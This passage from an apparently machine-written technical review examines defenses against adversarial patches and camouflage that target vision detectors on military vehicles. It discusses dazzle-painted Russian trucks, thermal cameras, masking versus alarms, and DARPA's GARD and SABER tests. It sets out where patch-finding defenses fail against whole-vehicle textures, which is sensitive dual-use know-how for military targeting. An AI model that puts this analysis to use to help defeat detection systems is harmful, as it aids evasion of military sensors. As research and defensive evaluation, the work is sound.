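### Defenses on vehicles and overhead images

None of these vehicle and camouflage studies tested a defense that locates the pattern. Shrestha and colleagues mention one, but they don't run it on their decals or give its scores. Pathak and colleagues designed it for drones, and it is model-agnostic, meaning it doesn't depend on a particular detector.

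Segment and Complete recovered about three-quarters of the lost precision on xView's overhead images, even under an adaptive attack. However, each pixel in those satellite images covers about 30 cm, so a 100-pixel square, the size used in the defense's main tests, would be 30 metres wide. The 1-metre decal in the example would be only about 3 pixels wide, so success against large pasted squares is poor evidence that the network would find the decal.

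The car "canary" in *Fight Fire with Fire* also did well on street scenes, but that result covers only patches on cars clearly visible to the detector, not paint over a whole vehicle or aerial views.

In the decal study, a plain grey square the size of the decal made SegFormer-B0 miss 8.2% of vehicles, compared with 12.7% for the optimized decal. A defense that found the decal perfectly and painted it grey would produce almost the same picture as the grey square, so it would prevent only about a third of the misses. The cargo design caused misses in just 0.1% of cases, so filling the area with a plausible vehicle surface could work much better. Zheng and colleagues found that the choice of fill mattered little for people, but that may not hold for vehicles viewed from above, where a blank square can cover much of the roof or cargo bed.

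Finding the decal by its saliency may also be difficult. When Shrestha and colleagues made Grad-CAM heat maps for the vehicle class on SegFormer-B0, only 0% to 6% of the total saliency lay inside the decal. The decal weakened the evidence for a vehicle beneath it without becoming salient itself. A filter that removes the most salient pixels would probably remove parts of the vehicle and leave the decal in place. This result applies only to segmentation because the researchers couldn't obtain usable heat maps for the object detectors.

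Shrestha and colleagues recommend that tests of defenses on vehicles include a harmless decal of the same size. The FCOS detector missed 5.3% of vehicles with their optimized decal and 4.9% with the harmless one. A defense that completely neutralized the adversarial pattern would therefore lower FCOS's miss rate by only about 0.4 percentage points. Any larger gain would have to come from undoing the effect of covering part of the vehicle.

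## What carries over to military camouflage

Since late May 2026, photographs on social media have shown Russian army trucks in bold black-and-white paint. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two patterns, one of roughly straight zebra stripes and one of swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both cover most of the truck, including its wheels and tires. They resemble the "dazzle" paint that Britain's Royal Navy introduced in 1917 to make a ship's course and speed harder to judge.

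The trucks carry supplies on roads that Ukrainian drones attack up to 200 km behind the front. Some of these drones are US-made Hornets. The broadcaster RFE/RL reports that a Hornet's operator selects an object, which AI may have flagged, and the drone then completes the strike. Pro-Russian bloggers say the paint is meant to confuse such software.

Outside experts disagree about whether the stripes could work. Geert De Cubber, who studies autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that the patterns would affect a detector whose training images contained nothing like them. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin also expects an effect, but a brief one. Ukraine could retrain its software on thousands of pictures of painted trucks, and Russia could then change the paint. One of the Russian bloggers doubted that the stripes would affect modern algorithms at all,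 according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 report.

Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting. Its spokesperson gave no details but said a human authorizes every strike. Brave1 also claims that Ukraine is adapting faster than Russia, according to Infobae's Spanish version of an article from *The Economist*. Brave1 is part of Ukraine's war effort and has published no figures to support the claim.

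None of this coverage reports a measured effect on a detector, or evidence that anyone optimized the patterns against one. Counting strikes wouldn't easily show whether the patterns affect detection. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години* cites a monitoring group that located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May, but most of that month came before the first reports of stripes. Even a later count would need to include how many striped and plain trucks the drones had a chance to see, because a striped truck may survive only because no drone flew over its road.

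Russia began laying old tires on the wings of parked bombers and strike aircraft around August 2023. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited the tires as an example of something that makes aircraft hard for many computer-vision models to recognize. Newdick treats her remark as confirmation of the tires' purpose. Her remark is good evidence that the US military takes the problem seriously, but she gave no error rates.

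Later reports show how hard it is to infer a purpose from a photograph. When some Russian military trucks were painted orange in August 2026, a Ukrainian official quoted in TSN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати військові вантажівки в інший колір* suggested that the army might be trying to confuse AI or have run out of blue paint. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) describes roadside decoys, apparently meant to fool drones with computer vision, and says there are no reliable data on their effectiveness.

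### Unfamiliar paint and adversarial textures

Paint can be out of distribution without being adversarial. Unfamiliar paint hides the colours and shapes that a detector has learned to associate with a truck. An adversarial texture also adds features computed to push the detector towards the wrong answer.

The random patterns in *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* help separate the two effects. When the researchers moved their simulated people to new backgrounds, average precision was 86 to 89 with random camouflage and 38 to 51 with optimized camouflage. Cutting out the figures left a visible outline, which may have made them easier to find in both cases. The random patterns alone did little to hinder detection, but person detectors are trained on people in many kinds of clothing. A detector trained mostly on dark green trucks could be much more sensitive to new paint.

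Unfamiliar paint also needs a different remedy, as the earlier example shows. The network in that example adds up evidence from 100 positions, normally +1 from each. Suppose it reports a truck if the total reaches 50, and a perfect mask sets every position it covers to zero.

| Case | Altered positions | Evidence from each | Total before masking | Total after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small adversarial patch | 5 | −19 | 0 | 95 |
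| Unfamiliar paint | 80 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Adversarial texture | 80 | −0.5 | −20 | 20 |

Masking restores the detection only for the small patch. Unfamiliar paint contains no misleading evidence to remove. Masking the texture removes the misleading evidence but leaves too little of the truck for the detector to recognize. This is only an illustration, since a real truck may keep a recognizable outline when blacked out.

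The defense families would probably respond to the two kinds of paint as follows. These are inferences from how the defenses work, not test results.

| Defense family | Unfamiliar black-and-white paint | Adversarial texture over the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel statistics | Gradient methods mark the edges, while entropy methods may not react | Depends on contrast and colours, which the attacker can restrict |
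| Internal responses | May find nothing extreme to clip or mask | Effect may be too spread out to stand out |
| Trained patch finders | May ignore it, or mistake it for a patch | Likely to miss it unless the training set included similar textures |
| Reconstruction | Likely to flag areas unlike the clean training images | May flag much of the vehicle |
| Detector training | Ordinary pictures of painted trucks should help | Adversarial training should help, but unevenly |

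In the first row, suppose the white has a brightness of 0.9 and the dark green 0.2. The difference of 0.7 exceeds the roughly 0.51 that ASD, the wavelet defense, needs to mark a straight edge. ASD would then blur the stripes, but the truck still wouldn't look plain green. Jedi, the entropy defense, would be more likely to flag the hedge behind the truck than the stripes. It might not flag the stripes at all, because two flat shades have at most 1 bit of entropy, though dirt and shadows would add more.

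SAC, the patch segmenter, probably masked harmless textures in the clothing simulations. It could also mask harmless stripes on a truck, though no one has published that comparison.

### Five assumptions behind the laboratory results

Most tests of detection-based defenses share the conditions in the left-hand column below. "Camouflaged" includes vehicles under nets, mud or foliage as well as those in ordinary disruptive paint.

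| Laboratory assumption | Does it hold for a camouflaged vehicle? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A bounded patch on an otherwise normal object | Usually not | Photographs of the trucks; inference for nets, mud and foliage |
| A clean reference for what is normal | Only if it includes camouflage in field conditions | Inference |
| A known object class | In part | Expert comment and inference |
| Visible light | Not for drones with thermal cameras | Expert comment |
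| Close range | Not during a distant search, but increasingly on approach | An overhead test and inference |

A bounded patch leaves most of an ordinary object visible for the defender to recognize. The paint on the Russian trucks leaves very little because it extends to the wheels. Nets and foliage also hide the vehicle's outline, which paint does not, and mud can cover a small area or nearly everything. A mask that fits any of these coverings perfectly may also remove the vehicle. A decal on a clean truck would still meet the laboratory assumption that most of the object stays visible. The attack in *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), a study of disguised uncrewed boats, also meets it. The attack places a square patch on the hull, typically about 35% as wide as the shorter side of the boat's detection box.

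Many defenses, including NutNet and Jedi, also need clean pictures as a reference for what is normal, but vehicles at war change appearance. Newdick lists log armour, cages, nets and rows of spikes among the additions to vehicles in Ukraine, most of them for purposes unrelated to computer vision.

Updating the reference to reduce false alarms can also let adversarial patches through. Suppose clean pictures of parked trucks have a mean entropy of 4 bits and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the operator sets the threshold two standard deviations above the mean, at 5 bits. A truck under branches measures 5.6 and causes a false alarm. After the operator adds field pictures, the mean is 5 bits, the standard deviation is 0.8 and the threshold rises to 6.6. The truck under branches now passes, but so does an adversarial patch that measures 6.2. These numbers are invented, but the same tradeoff applies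 to any defense with a fixed definition of "normal".

Harmless camouflage can set off more alarms than real attacks do. Suppose a defense examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 carry an adversarial pattern, 290 carry nets or branches, and 700 look ordinary. Suppose also that it flags 90% of the vehicles with adversarial patterns, 20% of those with nets or branches, and 2% of the ordinary ones. It then raises 9 correct alarms and 72 false ones, 58 of them from nets or branches, so only one alarm in nine is a real attack.

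Retraining on the new patterns can cause false alarms. Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher on military technology, told France 24 that software trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Newdick suggests that drones could be trained to look for the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield would look like them. That may be true of a particular road at a particular time, but a striped vehicle isn't necessarily military. Vesti.bg notes that British carmakers often use zebra-like paint on test cars to hide new designs from competitors.

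In laboratory tests, the defender usually knows which class matters, because the test measures whether the detector draws a box around a person in the picture. A military detector may have to tell similar vehicles apart. De Cubber points out that one trained on military buses shouldn't label school buses as military. Detectors with such narrow classes are probably less able to recognize a vehicle in unfamiliar paint. Masking could make this worse by removing the details that distinguish an army truck from a civilian one, while leaving enough for the detector to label it a truck. Nets and foliage can hide the same details.

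An attacker can make a detector mislabel an object instead of hiding the object from it. *When appearance and motion disagree* tests both kinds of attack on boats, and cites an earlier patch that made a detector label a car as a bus in over 90% of digital and physical trials. A test that counts only missing boxes would count a successful mislabeling attack as a failed one.

Thermal cameras record heat instead of colour. Marijan expects dazzle paint to offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on thermal imaging. Newdick says infrared sensors may be unaffected, especially at longer wavelengths. Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defense institute, cautions that the paint's effect also depends on how a drone combines its sensors and on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature. Dark stripes could also get hotter than white ones in the sun, so some of the pattern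 might remain visible to a thermal camera.

To work with a thermal camera, a defense built for colour photographs would need new thresholds based on clean thermal images, and a reconstruction network would need thermal training images. Using both cameras can help, because a hot engine in the thermal image where the colour detector finds no vehicle is a reason for an alarm. But nets, mud and foliage may block or change the heat signature, so a thermal view of a covered truck isn't a clean reference. An attacker can also target both sensors, as researchers did with clothing made from printed colours and aluminium film.

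Range affects both attackers and defenders. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, tested printed patches in a desert against detectors trained on overhead images. The attacks were far harder to make work than in earlier physical tests, and the researchers conclude that reports may overstate the real-world threat. Their finding does not cover the larger shapes that fit on a fully painted truck.

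Distance also changes during a single flight. A truck that is 8 pixels long at 1,000 metres is about 80 pixels long at 100 metres through the same lens. Newdick thinks the paint is probably meant for the search phase, when the software is still looking for targets, rather than the final approach. Close-range results could therefore matter only after the detector has found the truck or an operator has selected it.

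Newer attacks on people are starting to include a drone's view. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) limited their clothing patterns to common military colours and trained them on simulated views of different sizes. Varying the size raised the simulated attack success rate on Faster R-CNN from 58.96 to 93.02. They then filmed the printed clothes from a drone. But their simulated camera was only 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, well short of an overhead view, and results from clothing on a person are weak evidence for camouflage on a truck.

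### Mask, report or refer

A military system that finds a suspicious region can mask it and continue, report an unidentified anomaly, or send the image to a person. Masking is the fastest option and needs no radio link, and it can work well when a small patch covers part of a familiar object. When camouflage covers a whole vehicle, masking may leave nothing to detect, and the software then gives the same output as it would for an empty road.

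An alarm can leave the picture intact, while masking removes information from it. Once software has blacked out the suspicious region, any two pictures that differ only there become identical. An army truck in zebra paint, a civilian lorry with a large advertisement and a burned-out wreck could become the same black shape on the same road. No later step can recover the difference from the masked picture alone. A system that keeps the original and the mask can still produce the masked picture. It can also compare the original with a thermal image or earlier video frames, or run a new version of the detector on it.

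The masked pattern may also be the most useful evidence in the picture, because it shows that someone has changed the vehicle's appearance and gives engineers an example for retraining. RAND, a US research organization, draws a related lesson from electronic warfare, where one side gained by quickly recognizing that an opponent had defeated its equipment. A system that masks patterns without raising an alarm could keep failing unnoticed against a new paint scheme. This argument for alarms is an inference from how masking works, and it applies equally to nets and foliage.

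An anomaly report has to stay separate from a target identification, because a camouflaged truck and an unusual civilian vehicle both differ from the training images. If software treats every anomaly as hostile, the defense's false alarms could lead to attacks on the wrong objects.

Some alarms can use evidence that paint doesn't change, such as motion. *When appearance and motion disagree* examines whether a boat's apparent class fits the way it moves. For example, if the detector labels a boat as a slow cargo vessel but it accelerates like a speedboat, the label would be worth checking. This method works better when camouflage changes a boat's label than when it hides the boat, because an undetected boat has no apparent class to compare, unless radar or another sensor is tracking it. The method would probably help less on a road, where army and civilian trucks move similarly.

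Referral to a person exploits a weakness of dazzle paint, which Humphreys notes people can easily see through. An operator using a thermal camera may not notice the stripes, according to the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, quoted by Vesti.bg. Infobae reports that remote operators still fly most combat drones, and CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes human oversight as critical in Ukrainian decisions to engage a target.

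But human authorization mainly protects against striking the wrong object. If an operator supervises several drones and looks only at what the software flags, the operator never sees a truck that the software misses. So even if a human approves every strike, as Brave1 says, the paint may still hide trucks during the search. An anomaly report would help, because it sends the operator pictures in which the detector found something strange but no truck.

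Referral also takes time and a working connection. In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles, an operator would have to review 81 alarms to find 9 attacks, which may be acceptable for a reconnaissance team but not for someone watching several live feeds. Lauren Kahn, a CSET analyst, told France 24 that electronic warfare has pushed developers towards drones that can operate without a link vulnerable to jamming. A drone without a link can't refer an anomaly to an operator, so its designers have to decide in advance how it responds. It could keep the original image, look again from another angle or leave the object alone.

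### What official tests have published

The US military's research agency, DARPA, has funded work on both defenses and realistic tests. DARPA's *GARD* describes a program to develop defenses against broad categories of attack. The program's public outputs include APRICOT, the collection of photographed patches used in many of the defense tests, and Armory, a software testbed. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the program was ending and that its tools were going to the Pentagon's digital and AI office, which could adapt them for military use.

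Armory's published results include tests on overhead images, which are closer to a drone's view than pedestrian photographs are. In Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation* (2021), an undefended detector had a mean average precision of 28.4 on 100 clean images, and a baseline defense lowered it to 23.2. The table below gives the scores with patches.

| Attack | Patch width, pixels | No defense | Baseline defense |
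|---|---|---|---|
| Masked PGD | 50 | 14.2 | 13.9 |
| Masked PGD | 75 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Masked PGD | 100 | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| Robust DPatch | 50 | 19.3 | 18.4 |
| Robust DPatch | 75 | 18.4 | 14.6 |
| Robust DPatch | 100 | 17.3 | 16.5 |

The defense helped slightly in two cases and made things worse in four. Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation* gives a similar result for another patch scenario, where one attack succeeded 99% of the time with or without the defense and the other's success rate rose from 56% to 61% with it. Both baselines use patches rather than painted vehicles, and neither table identifies the defense, which may not have tried to locate the patch. SAC did much better on xView, so these baselines don't show that finding patches from above is hopeless.

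DARPA's newer program, SABER, is meant to bring such tests closer to combat. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says that most demonstrations have taken place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and have access to the AI's inner workings. SABER will assemble a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in a series of exercises over 24 months. The team will have to consider several sensors at once. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a question about the test systems describes a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras.

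DARPA's *SABER* gives no results. It states that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the security risks to AI on the battlefield remain largely unknown. BAE Systems received a SABER contract on 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) values the contract at $3.9 million. If the 24 months run from that award, the exercises would continue until early 2028.
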